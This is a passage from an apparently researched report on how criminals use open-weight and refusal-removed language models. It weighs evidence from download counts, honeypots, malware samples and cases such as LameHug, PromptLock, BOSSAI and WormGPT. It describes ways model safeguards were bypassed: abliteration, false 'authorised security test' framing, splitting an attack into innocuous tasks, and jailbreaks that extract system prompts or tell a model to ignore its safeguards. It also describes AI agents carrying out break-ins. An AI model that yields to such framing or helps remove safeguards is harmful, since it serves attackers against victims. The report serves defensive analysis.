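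Automation explains much of the recent rise. In November 2025, a free program that automatically removes a model's refusals came into wide use. Uploads of original altered models rose from about 89 a month before then to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of people making these models rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, though 61 percent of the makers published only one.

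The totals are approximate. 10a Labs used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results, and the model discarded about 30 percent as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

A model labelled uncensored may still refuse harmful requests. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 84 models that their method had classified as uncensored. On average, these answered 69 percent of 55 harmful requests, compared with 23 percent for 22 ordinary models. For requests about fraud and deception, the figures were 79 and 25 percent. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so these figures are rough.

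### What downloads do and don't show

Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That is about 179 million downloads in total, which seems to indicate very high demand for models without safeguards.

But the most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with almost 20 million downloads, is the original Mistral 7B. Mistral published it without safety measures as a base for others to build on, so nobody had to remove its refusals. The list includes it because Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one that lacks proper safeguards, which also covers models that never had any. The top ten includes two more Mistral models and four text generators from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families, which predate ChatGPT. Together, these seven models account for about 40 percent of the 179 million downloads. Fewer than 8 percent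 of the models on the list had more than 10,000 downloads.

Criminals can use ordinary models too. GPT-J reportedly powered an early version of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. But many students and researchers also used GPT-J, so its 5.9 million downloads don't measure criminal interest.

In April 2026, Orr wrote that altered models had "millions of downloads", under a headline ending "Millions Download Dangerous LLMs". The headline counts downloads as people, although automated systems account for many downloads. Downloads can also understate the number of users, since a gang of ten might download a model once and share it on a memory stick. Download counts also don't show what users wanted the models for.

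Software built around altered models is somewhat better evidence of what people intend to do with them. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It classed 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, creating malicious software or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. That last category is very broad. Of all the projects, 37 percent were general chatbots, 16 percent were cybersecurity tools and another 16 percent were programs for processing documents. Only nine were dedicated generators of malicious software.

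Few of the projects seem to have attracted much attention. GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and the 1,643 projects averaged seven stars each, about 11,600 in total. Some may have many users who never leave a star, and others may be weekend experiments that never worked. GPT-5 sorted these projects too, so the 25 percent figure may be too high or too low.

### Hugging Face's uneven moderation

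According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face's rules forbid content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to computer systems, and content meant to generate malicious code. Another clause lets Hugging Face restrict models case by case even if they don't clearly break a specific rule. ConductAtlas says the clause gives no criteria for these decisions.

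The rules do not clearly cover a model that no longer refuses requests. Such a model can write malicious code, but its maker may not have designed it for that. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3 without those words in its name, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader's version was also still available, although its description said it was "built for offensive cybersecurity" and its makers had tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and left the others.

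A ban on models designed for crime is hard to apply partly because it depends on how the uploader describes the model. Two files with the same weights can have different descriptions, and an uploader can change a description in a minute. A rule against all altered models would be easier to apply, but it would also remove models that people use lawfully, and Hugging Face would still have to find the altered models. Lin and colleagues write that the site does not check uploads for such models in advance and acts only when users report something. In Transformer's 2025 article about image models, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a Hugging Face spokesperson said that the company's team was always looking for content that broke its guidelines, and asked readers to report any they found.

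As of mid-2025, 16.5 percent of the models that Lin and colleagues identified carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label. This share is a poor measure of how well the site enforces its rules, because the list includes the original Mistral 7B and other ordinary models.

Removing a model often leaves copies of it behind. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list had spread to five other sites. 10a Labs concludes that removing an original has little effect, but that the supply of copies is vulnerable because three accounts made 52 percent of them. One of these accounts, which made 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Blocking such accounts would make altered models less convenient to find and run. But the effect might not last, because much of the repackaging is automatic and others could take it over.

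Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says convenience matters. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this was different from offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. The difference matters most for petty fraudsters, who may lack the money or skill to alter a large model.

### The case for models that do not refuse

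Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the program behind the recent surge, sees refusal training as censorship. He told Stokel-Walker that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. He told NPR that AI models are like search engines, and that criminals use them because they are tools. He also objects to a few companies deciding what people may ask. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

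Comparing open-weight models to search engines is reasonable for the information they provide, much of which is available elsewhere, but less so for oversight. A search company can remove a result and may have records that police can request, but often neither is possible with a model on somebody's laptop. A model can also write a fraudulent letter, whereas a search engine would only find examples.

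Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for vetted defenders give the argument about power some support, because small firms may struggle to join them. But an altered copy of a model is equally available to a small firm and its attackers, and counting files doesn't show which of them gains more.

Security work provides the most concrete examples of lawful need. Noam Schwartz of Alice, a company that warns about altered models, told NPR that the models can help catch criminals and study cybersecurity. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, said that police could use them to simulate possible attacks.

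Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in supports part of this case. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explains that the investigation meant submitting large amounts of real attack material to a model. The episode is a good argument for giving defenders a model they can run themselves, but a weaker one for removing every refusal, since a model that helps analyse an attack does not also need to write phishing pages.

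Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether such models should be on the site.

Some companies now sell models with refusals removed, which hobbyists give away for free. A startup in Palo Alto called Abliteration launched an altered version of GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and advertises AI that "doesn't say no". According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the startup offers the model for offensive hacking and security testing, and seems to be targeting developers annoyed by refusals from models such as Fable 5. A spokesperson said its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

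Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. But if Abliteration runs the model on its own servers, it can at least monitor its customers, as any hosting company can.

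## Tracing an open-weight model in an actual attack

Investigators have found open-weight models in several real attacks. In the clearest criminal case, somebody running models with their refusals removed stole medical data from emergency services in Taiwan in 2026. Many other reported cases were experiments, failed attempts or espionage. In some, the attackers also used hosted models, which makes it hard to tell what the open-weight model contributed.

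### Where the evidence comes from

Victims can often work out what an attacker did, but rarely which model the attacker used. In May 2026 the security company Sysdig documented an attack by an AI agent, a program that lets a model carry out a series of actions by itself. The agent started from one software flaw and reached an internal database in four steps. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) explains that Sysdig could not see the computer running the model, so the company never learned how the model reasoned. To identify a model, investigators usually need evidence from a honeypot, a malicious program, the attacker's own computer or a hosting company.

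A honeypot that poses as an exposed AI server records everything a visitor sends. This includes an attack tool's full instructions, which the tool has to send every time because a model keeps no memory between requests. These records are good evidence of what the visitor was trying to do but weaker evidence of who it was, because the internet address may belong to a rented or hacked computer.

A malicious program may contain a model's name, the requests it sends to the model, or a key that gives access to somebody's account. These show what the program was designed to do, but not that anybody used it. SentinelLABS spent a year searching for such programs on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for virus scanners to check. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports that the search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 access keys. Harmless programs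 can contain keys too, so the team also looked for written instructions to a model and used another model to judge whether they were malicious. One program the team found, MalTerminal, was designed to use OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware, but The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported no evidence that anyone had deployed it. Searching for keys is also more likely to find programs that use hosted models, because a program that uses a model on the attacker's own server may not need a key.

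Logs on the attacker's own computer are usually the fullest evidence because they can contain both the requests and the model's answers, but they may not show whether the crime was carried out. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, collected many such logs in 2026. From one log, Talos could confirm that a model wrote a series of manipulative marketing emails, but not that anyone sent them. Most of the programs that left these logs, such as Claude Code and Codex, normally use hosted models, so the collection doesn't reliably show how often attackers run models themselves. When a model refused a task, one person in the collection switched to an uncensored model, which completed it.

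A hosting company's records can connect requests to an account, but the account may be stolen.

Most of the cases below came to light because an attacker made a mistake or used a server that somebody was watching. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they probably overrepresent attackers who are careless or use other people's servers.

### A hacking tool on a borrowed server

On 12 June 2026 somebody connected an automated hacking tool to an Ollama server that Sysdig was monitoring. The server was open to the internet and had no password. For about eight and a half hours, the tool sent the model requests for help with each stage of a break-in, from identifying a target's software to writing attack code and planning the next step. The most frequent request, made well over a hundred times, was to find passwords and other secrets in a file. The tool reconnected on 14 June for three more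 sessions totalling about six and a half hours.

The tool started with a few stages, and Sysdig watched the tool's author add more during the day and rewrite some of the instructions several times. The instructions always told the model it was taking part in an authorised security test. Clark treats this as a way to keep the model cooperative, not as evidence that anyone had given permission.

Sysdig attributes all four sessions to one actor because they used the same tool against the same practice targets and came from home or small-business internet connections in India. Three of the four internet addresses belonged to a provider in Hyderabad. These similarities are good reason to think one person or group was responsible, but they do not show who it was.

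The names of the models that the tool requested do not show which model it used. It requested at least seven by name. Three were hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an Ollama server does not have. Anthropic's Claude never received a request, so it would be wrong to report that the tool "used Claude". The other four were open-weight: small versions of Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen with 4 to 8 billion weights, and a version of Llama with 70 billion weights and its refusals removed, which the tool requested only in its first attempts. Clark does not say which of these four answered.

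As far as Sysdig could tell, nobody was harmed. Every target was on a private network. Some were fictitious websites the operator had set up for practice, and others were in an address range used by HackTheBox, a training service for security testers. Clark writes that the intention behind the tool "is still unclear" and that it could have legitimate uses, although using somebody else's server without permission is illegal. The post's subtitle is less careful and describes the people building such tools as "attackers". The case shows that somebody used an exposed host to develop a hacking tool, but not that the tool was ever used against a real victim.

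Zenity Labs, part of another security company, caught three more operators on its honeypots in the spring of 2026. One connected Strix, an automated security testing program, to a honeypot and directed it at a real French auction site. The operator repeatedly told Strix to try again, which suggests that a person was steering the attack, but Zenity blocked the attack before it could finish. Zenity could not tell whether the auction site had agreed to a test, though a hired tester would have little reason to use a stranger's server.

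Another operator supplied a set of 150 hacking tools but named no target. The last one forbade the model to give warnings or refuse, then sent only test messages such as "hello". That operator's software also sent a GitHub username, which led Zenity to an anonymous account that probably belonged to the same person.

### What 91,403 attack sessions consisted of

GreyNoise, a company that records scanning and attacks across the internet, counted 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Most of the sessions were attempts to find access to hosted models, so the figure does not measure how often criminals tried to misuse open-weight ones.

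Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions, or 88 percent, in eleven days. Their requests used more than 73 model names, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as well as open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. The messages were harmless. The most common was "hi", and another asked how many states there are in the United States. GreyNoise believes the visitor was trying to learn which model was answering, without setting off an alarm. The purpose, according to GreyNoise, was to find badly configured servers that pass requests on to a company's paid account.

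Both addresses had a long record of attacks on other software, so GreyNoise attributes the sessions to a professional who was building a list of targets. The inference is reasonable, but the sessions contain no fraud or malicious code, and nobody knows what the visitor did with the list. The honeypots also recorded a campaign that tried to make servers contact outside addresses, which GreyNoise thinks was probably run by security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

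### Theft and resale of model access

A list of such servers is valuable because people will pay for access to them. In 2024 Sysdig coined "LLMjacking" for running a model at somebody else's expense, originally with stolen passwords to cloud accounts. Its often-quoted figure of $46,000 a day was an estimate of a victim's worst-case cost, not an actual bill. By 2025, according to Clark, a black market had developed in which resellers passed customers' requests to stolen accounts.

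Reselling stolen access makes a hosting company's records less useful for tracing an attacker. Suppose a thief steals a software firm's key to a hosted model and sells access to twenty people, one of whom uses it to write phishing emails. The hosting company has the text of the emails, but it recorded them under the software firm's name and billed that firm.

An exposed host running an open-weight model leaves investigators even less evidence to follow, because visitors need no account and nobody receives an itemised bill. Clark points out that an owner who does not know the server is open is unlikely to read its logs, and may notice only that the computer is under heavy load.

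A thief who steals access to a hosted model gets a more capable model that they would otherwise have to pay for, but is still subject to any safeguards the company applies. Open-weight models are already free, so using an exposed host only spares the thief the hardware, the electricity and the risk of leaving a payment record. Most exposed hosts run small models, for which that saving is modest.

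### LameHug and other cases involving states

In July 2025 Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported a malicious program that used an open-weight model to write its commands. Government bodies had received the program as an attachment to emails that appeared to come from a ministry official. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) identified the program as LameHug and the model as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Coder.

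LameHug sent the model two fixed requests, one for commands to collect details of the infected computer and its network, and one for commands to copy the user's documents into a single folder. The program ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers. Neither request mentioned spying, and an office technician might ask for much the same thing, so the attackers did not need to remove the model's refusals.

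The evidence about the model is strong because Simonovich recovered the exact requests from copies of the program, as described in *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025), published by the security company Cato Networks. The evidence about the attackers is weaker. CERT-UA linked them to the group APT28 with "moderate" confidence, but gave no reasons, as the British law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). Russian special services control APT28, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP. If the link is right, LameHug was a tool for espionage rather than crime for profit.

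LameHug is also a poor example of the dangers of self-hosting, because the attackers did not run the model themselves. The program sent its requests through Hugging Face, using about 270 access keys, so Hugging Face could keep records and cancel the keys.

The model may have added nothing to the attack. Wiz, a cloud security company, argues in *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* that the attackers could have had the commands written in advance and put them directly in the program. That would have let them test the commands and avoid contacting an AI service that might keep logs. Commands that vary each time might get past some virus scanners, but Wiz suspects that the attackers mainly liked the novelty. Simonovich thinks the attack was a trial, because the code was simple and did little to hide its use of AI. CERT-UA's alert describes what the program collects but not how many documents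 the attackers obtained.

Later reports connect Chinese state groups with DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), such groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI. AI may explain part of the increase, but the timing alone cannot rule out other causes, such as more staff or new orders.

### How a university project became criminal ransomware

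The PromptLock case shows how correctly identifying a model can still lead to a false story about criminals. On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first ransomware powered by AI. The program contained instructions for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, and reached the model through Ollama. The model would write code on the spot to search, copy and encrypt a victim's files.

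ESET called the program a proof of concept in that first announcement and had not seen it in any attack. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* nevertheless carried the line "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models".

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at New York University (NYU) built PromptLock to test whether a model could run a ransomware attack without human help. Md Raz, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. ESET found it there and, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, knew only that the uploader was in the United States. On 3 September ESET added a note about the study to its article, but maintained that PromptLock was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

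The files on VirusTotal were good evidence that somebody had written a program to use gpt-oss for ransomware, but not that this person was a criminal. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, including a victim, a criminal checking whether scanners recognise a new program, or a researcher doing the same. An American uploader and unfinished code were consistent with all three. An accurate headline would have been "Unknown author writes ransomware that uses an OpenAI model". ESET would have needed evidence such as an infected computer or a victim with a ransom demand to justify the word "hackers".

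The program is still relevant to crime despite the correction. Raz and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because a hosting company might refuse the requests or suspend the account, and a criminal would have the same reason to choose them. They also did not need to remove the models' refusals, because they divided the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate and never gave the model the whole plan. The model still refused a few of these tasks.

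But their test left out much of what makes a ransomware attack difficult. They assumed the attacker had already got into the computer, and did not test spreading to other machines, evading security software or collecting a payment. The program does not work outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

### Attackers who exposed their own logs

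In a case from May 2026, an attacker sent an order to their AI agent over the messaging service Telegram, and the agent responded by sharing its entire home folder on the open internet. The folder contained logs, access keys and lists of targets. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it and traced it to a Chinese-speaking hacker in the city of Zhuhai.

The agent used DeepSeek to choose targets and try to break into them. When its first attempt failed, it looked for a more promising flaw and chose one in n8n, a program that automates office tasks. An internet search listed 25,209 computers in China running n8n. The agent took a sample of about 100, checked roughly 40 and found three running a vulnerable version. The attack also required a web form that anybody could use without logging in, and the agent found none, so it failed again.

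The hacker did more damage by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers at others. Unit 42 counts more than 460 targets across the automated and manual attacks. A report that a hacker who used DeepSeek attacked 460 targets and stole data would be accurate, but most readers would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek carried out the thefts. The full extent of the damage is unknown because the hacker deleted a file listing further targets.

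This hacker did not run DeepSeek privately either, but sent requests to the developer's own API, so DeepSeek could have noticed them. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused related requests and that it had already closed an account it believes belonged to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably chose DeepSeek because it was more permissive. If so, the choice depended on how the company ran its service, and the hacker could have done the same if DeepSeek had never published the weights.

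The security company CrowdStrike found four more groups that had left their servers open, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). The groups were active between May and August 2026, and one compromised at least 15 health care organisations in Argentina. They mostly used Claude but also used DeepSeek, so counting the 15 organisations as victims of an open-weight model would require evidence of which model helped in each attack.

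In November, *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on a DeepSeek agent that the research group Malbear Labs had discovered. The word "jailbroken" in the headline doesn't show whether the attackers ran their own copy of the model or used a company's servers.

### Stolen ambulance records in Taiwan

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, provides the strongest evidence that altered models have been used in crime. Acronis examined the whole system of an operator in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries.

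The operator first tried models that still refused harmful requests. Commercial models helped build the system but repeatedly declined to look for flaws or exploit them, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-weight models also refused and lectured the operator about the law. The operator then turned to abliterated models running on local hardware.

The open-weight models did not refuse, but they were less effective and limited by the hardware. The agents made mistakes and produced more material than one person could check. The operator had told the agents not to ask for guidance, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they decided it was outside their task.

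Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services, and the theft of medical and other personal data. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) adds that the operator collected data from organisations in three countries. The larger figures, which Lagonsin (2026) repeats in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*, are for organisations the operator targeted, and many of those attacks may have achieved nothing.

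Acronis presumed that the motive was money but could not confirm it. Two weeks later, Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reported that investigators had identified three suspects and detained two. The investigators suspect the three of selling ambulance data to funeral homes, which could use it to find bereaved families before their competitors did. Acronis described a single operator, so the other suspects may have had a different role, such as selling the data. The suspicion has not been proved, but if it is correct, this was an ordinary crime for money with identifiable victims.

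The case largely answers three of the questions that any claim of misuse raises: the altered models were available, they were good enough to be of some use, and a suspected criminal used them. How much harm they added is less clear. The refusals suggest that the operator could not easily have got the same help from ordinary models. But Acronis does not know what those models would have done if the operator had forged a letter of permission, and Cisco Talos found that just claiming to own the target was often enough to get help. The operator might also have broken into some of the organisations by hand, as the hacker in Zhuhai did.

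The table compares eight of the cases.

| Case | Model | Evidence | Actor | Was a victim harmed? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug, July 2025 | Qwen 2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face | Requests and access keys in the program | APT28, with moderate confidence | Government bodies received the program | How many documents the attackers obtained |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, through Ollama | Program files on VirusTotal | University researchers | No | Nothing important, since the authors came forward |
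| Probes of AI servers, December 2025 to January 2026 | Mostly a search for paid hosted models | 80,469 honeypot sessions | Probably a professional attacker | None known | What the visitor did with the results |
| Attempt on a French auction site, March 2026 | Whatever the exposed server offered | Instructions sent to a honeypot | Unknown | No, Zenity Labs blocked the attempt | Whether the operator tried again on another server |
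| Hacking tool on a borrowed server, June 2026 | Four open-weight models requested by name, one with refusals removed | Instructions sent to a server that Sysdig watched | One unidentified actor in India | None known, all targets were for practice | Which model answered, and what the tool was for |
| Hacker in Zhuhai, May 2026 | DeepSeek, through its developer's API | Logs on the hacker's exposed server | A Chinese-speaking hacker | Yes, but in the manual attacks | How many other targets the hacker reached |
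| Four groups found by CrowdStrike, May to August 2026 | Mostly Claude, also DeepSeek | The groups' exposed servers | Four groups working in different languages | Yes, including at least 15 health care organisations | How much DeepSeek contributed |
| BOSSAI, reported November 2026 | Abliterated models on local hardware, with commercial models for building the system | The operator's own system | An operator in Taiwan; investigators have three suspects | Yes, theft of medical and personal data | How much the operator could have stolen without the altered models |

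## Studying criminal AI services, scams and fraud

Criminals who don't want to run a model themselves can buy access to one through services advertised under names like WormGPT and FraudGPT. Researchers who obtained some of these services found that most relied on hosted models and only a few on open-weight ones. Some sellers took the money and delivered nothing. Evidence about scams and fraud rarely shows which model was used, so most of it concerns AI in general.

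### The original WormGPT

WormGPT, the best-known name among criminal AI services, ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights that the research group EleutherAI had published in 2021. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that WormGPT's creator announced the service in March 2023 on Hack Forums, an underground forum, and released it in June. A subscription cost roughly €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

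Anyone could download GPT-J for free, so WormGPT's subscribers were paying for convenience and for any extra training the seller had done. On 8 August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs published the creator's name. The service closed the same day, and its makers blamed the media attention.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a forum post by people who said they had built a similar service, also on GPT-J. The posters wrote that it was just a chatbot without restrictions, and that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. They were complaining about press coverage, which gave them a reason to play the product down, but experienced forum members had already reached the same view.

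### Buying a service to see what is inside

Researchers have to obtain a criminal AI service to find out what it does, because an advertisement shows only what the seller promises. Lin, Liao and colleagues did so in 2023 for their paper *Malla* (2024), which uses "Malla" as an abbreviation for malicious applications built on language models. They searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 25 that advertised a total of 14 such services.

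The team obtained nine of the 14, buying seven and getting two as free samples. One seller grew suspicious when they asked what the product could do, and refused to deal with them. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose sellers promised on their websites to email access automatically, but they never received it.

Only those 14 of the study's 212 "real-world Mallas" were for sale in criminal markets, though summaries of the study often cite the total. The other 198 were chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can set up a chatbot by writing instructions for an existing model. The team counted a chatbot as malicious if its public description suggested bad intent and it gave at least one usable answer to a malicious request in three tries. These 198 are evidence that many people wrote instructions to get round a model's safeguards, but not that those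 people were criminals.

Buying a service is the only reliable way to learn whether it exists and works. But the money goes to criminals, and wary sellers may turn researchers away. Lin and colleagues got approval from their university's ethics board and always asked for a free sample first. A purchase also shows only how a service works at the time, because the seller can switch to a different model the next day without telling anyone.

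### The models behind the services

To identify the models, the team read the source code of some services and watched the network traffic of others. For three services, they also trained a program to recognise which of six candidate models had written an answer, and it was right about 87 percent of the time. The program would misidentify any model outside the six because it can only choose among them, but in these three cases its results agreed with the other clues.

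Six of the nine services used hosted models from OpenAI. Two others, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, consisted of jailbreak prompts for ordinary chatbots. Only FreedomGPT used an open-weight model, an altered version of Meta's Llama 2. Among the 198 chatbots on public websites, two used an open-weight model and 196 used hosted ones from OpenAI or Anthropic. The split among these chatbots is weak evidence of what criminals prefer, because users of Poe and FlowGPT can choose only from the models those sites offer.

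The study's use of "uncensored" makes the open-weight share look larger than it was. Lin and colleagues list four "uncensored" models, but two of them, OpenAI's Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, were available only through the company's API. A reader who took "uncensored" to mean "open-weight" would wrongly count WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, which all ran on Davinci models. Those three services stopped working when OpenAI retired the models on 4 January 2024, while FreedomGPT was still available that March.

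FreedomGPT lasted longer but did not perform especially well. The team gave each service the same malicious requests three times. When asked for malicious code, FreedomGPT produced a program that would compile in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 67 percent for EscapeGPT, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Compiling is a basic check that code is complete and free of certain errors. None of FreedomGPT's phishing pages passed the team's checks, though most of its phishing emails were easy to read.

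Hosted models did no better at a harder task, writing code to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre program. The team got 50 programs from the nine services, of which 22 compiled and none worked. These results are for the models of 2023, but open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 now build working exploits in tests.

### WormGPT as a brand name

After the original WormGPT closed, other sellers took over its name. Simonovich got access to two later versions, which their sellers had advertised on BreachForums in October 2024 and February 2025. Customers used both through Telegram, where the channel for the October version had about 7,500 members. Both versions wrote a phishing email and a script for stealing passwords from a Windows computer.

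Simonovich then used jailbreaks to make each chatbot disclose its system prompt. The February version turned out to be Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with instructions to ignore its safeguards. The October version's system prompt included an instruction not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is one of Mistral's open-weight models. The chatbot also gave technical details about itself that match Mixtral's design.

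Those details are weak evidence, since models often make things up about themselves and the design of Mixtral is public. The system prompt is stronger evidence, because a seller would have little reason to mention Mixtral to a different model. But even if the October version used Mixtral, the seller may have rented access to it from a hosting company.

One of the two services that Simonovich checked used an open-weight model, as did one of the nine that the Malla team obtained. These counts don't support CyberScoop's statement that such services are "usually cobbled together from open-source models and other toolsets", but both samples are small and neither is random.

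The table groups the services by what a buyer got.

| Service | What was behind it | How researchers found out | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J | Published accounts of the service | Open-weight model |
| FreedomGPT, 2023 | Altered Llama 2 | The service's own files, and a program that recognises a model's answers | Open-weight model |
| WormGPT, October 2024 version | Mixtral | Leaked system prompt | Open-weight model, though perhaps on a company's servers |
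| WormGPT, February 2025 version | Grok | Leaked system prompt | Hosted model |
| WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, 2023 | OpenAI's Davinci models | Source code | Hosted model |
| DarkGPT, 2023 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | The seller's claim, and a program that recognises a model's answers | Hosted model |
| BadGPT, EscapeGPT and XXXGPT, 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Network traffic or the page hosting the chatbot | Hosted model |
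| FraudGPT, 2023 and 2025 | No working product found | Two research teams tried to buy it | Apparent fraud on buyers |

### Sellers who cheat their customers

FraudGPT's seller promised undetectable malware, phishing pages and millions of sample phishing emails. In 2025 Cisco Talos described its attempt to buy access. After long negotiations on Telegram, the seller supplied a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency for a program that would supposedly get past the login page. Several other would-be customers said the seller had cheated them.

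Together with the Malla team's lost payment, this is good evidence that the seller was running a fraud, although someone else may have received a working product. A news report that lists what FraudGPT "can do" is probably repeating a fraudster's advertisement. Counting advertisements has the same weakness, because the total includes fake services as well as real ones.

Sellers still defraud people trying to buy access to hosted models. Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in 2026 in sellers offering cheap access to Claude that they did not have.

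### Prices and WormGPT's revenue

Prices in the Malla study ranged from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month. Lin and colleagues compare the top price with the $399 that another seller wanted for a computer worm, and conclude that AI services are a cheaper source of malicious code. But the team never got access to the $199 service, BLACKHATGPT. Chatbot customers also have to turn the answers they get into working malware, while the worm was supposedly finished.

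The study found that WormGPT took in $28,325 in under two months. The team found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used and looked up the payments to them in public records. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the addresses received 84 payments totalling 0.2414 bitcoin and 2.4116 ether.

The dollar figure appears to be a mistake. The study values 0.2414 bitcoin at $26,783 and the ether at $1,542, but these are roughly the prices of one whole bitcoin and one whole ether in the autumn of 2023. At those prices, the bitcoin payments were worth about $6,500 and the ether payments about $3,700, or $10,200 altogether. That is about $121 per payment, which fits a service that charged around €100 a month.

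Even the lower figure includes payments that bought no access to a model, because the Malla team and several forum users paid for WormGPT and received nothing. The payments also continued for five weeks after Simonovich says the service closed. Either WormGPT's sellers kept selling subscriptions after announcing its closure, or somebody else was collecting money in its name.

### What people write on criminal forums

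Forums show what many people say about a tool, including those who never buy anything. Hughes and colleagues, from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and two Scottish universities, used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 discussions that contained words such as "AI", "GPT" or "model" and dated from between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others. They later extended the collection to July 2026.

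Hughes and colleagues found much curiosity about services like WormGPT but very little sign that anyone had benefited from them. In most forum posts, users asked for free access or speculated about the future. Those who had tried the services often reported that the code did not work unless they knew how to fix it. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used such a service to learn hacking or build a working tool. Beginners could already get ready-made scripts on the same forums, often for free.

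Interest in these services has also fallen since early 2024, as forum users turned to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. By late 2024 they were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. Some then began to share jailbreaks for open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but they found these models slower, less useful and demanding on hardware. Cisco Talos similarly reports that many criminals choose hosted models because good uncensored models need powerful computers and the criminal services on sale are often fraudulent.

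These findings are the most direct evidence of what criminals think of open-weight models, but they may be out of date. The complaints about quality come from posts written before 2026, and even the extended collection ends in July 2026, a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

The study also can't show how much of the discussion concerned open-weight models. Hughes and colleagues counted mentions of six AI products over time, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and all six are hosted. Their count of AI discussions by topic is probably too low, because the program that sorted the discussions failed to assign a topic to 44 percent of those on boards devoted to AI.

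How researchers select posts can change their findings. Hughes and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on their own computers to find discussions about using AI to write code. It picked out 2,603 of the 97,895 discussions, and about four in five were relevant. Reading only these would have suggested that AI coding was a major topic on the forums. The random samples showed that it was a minor one and that other uses, which the model had not been told to look for, were much more common.

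### How far to trust the sceptical findings

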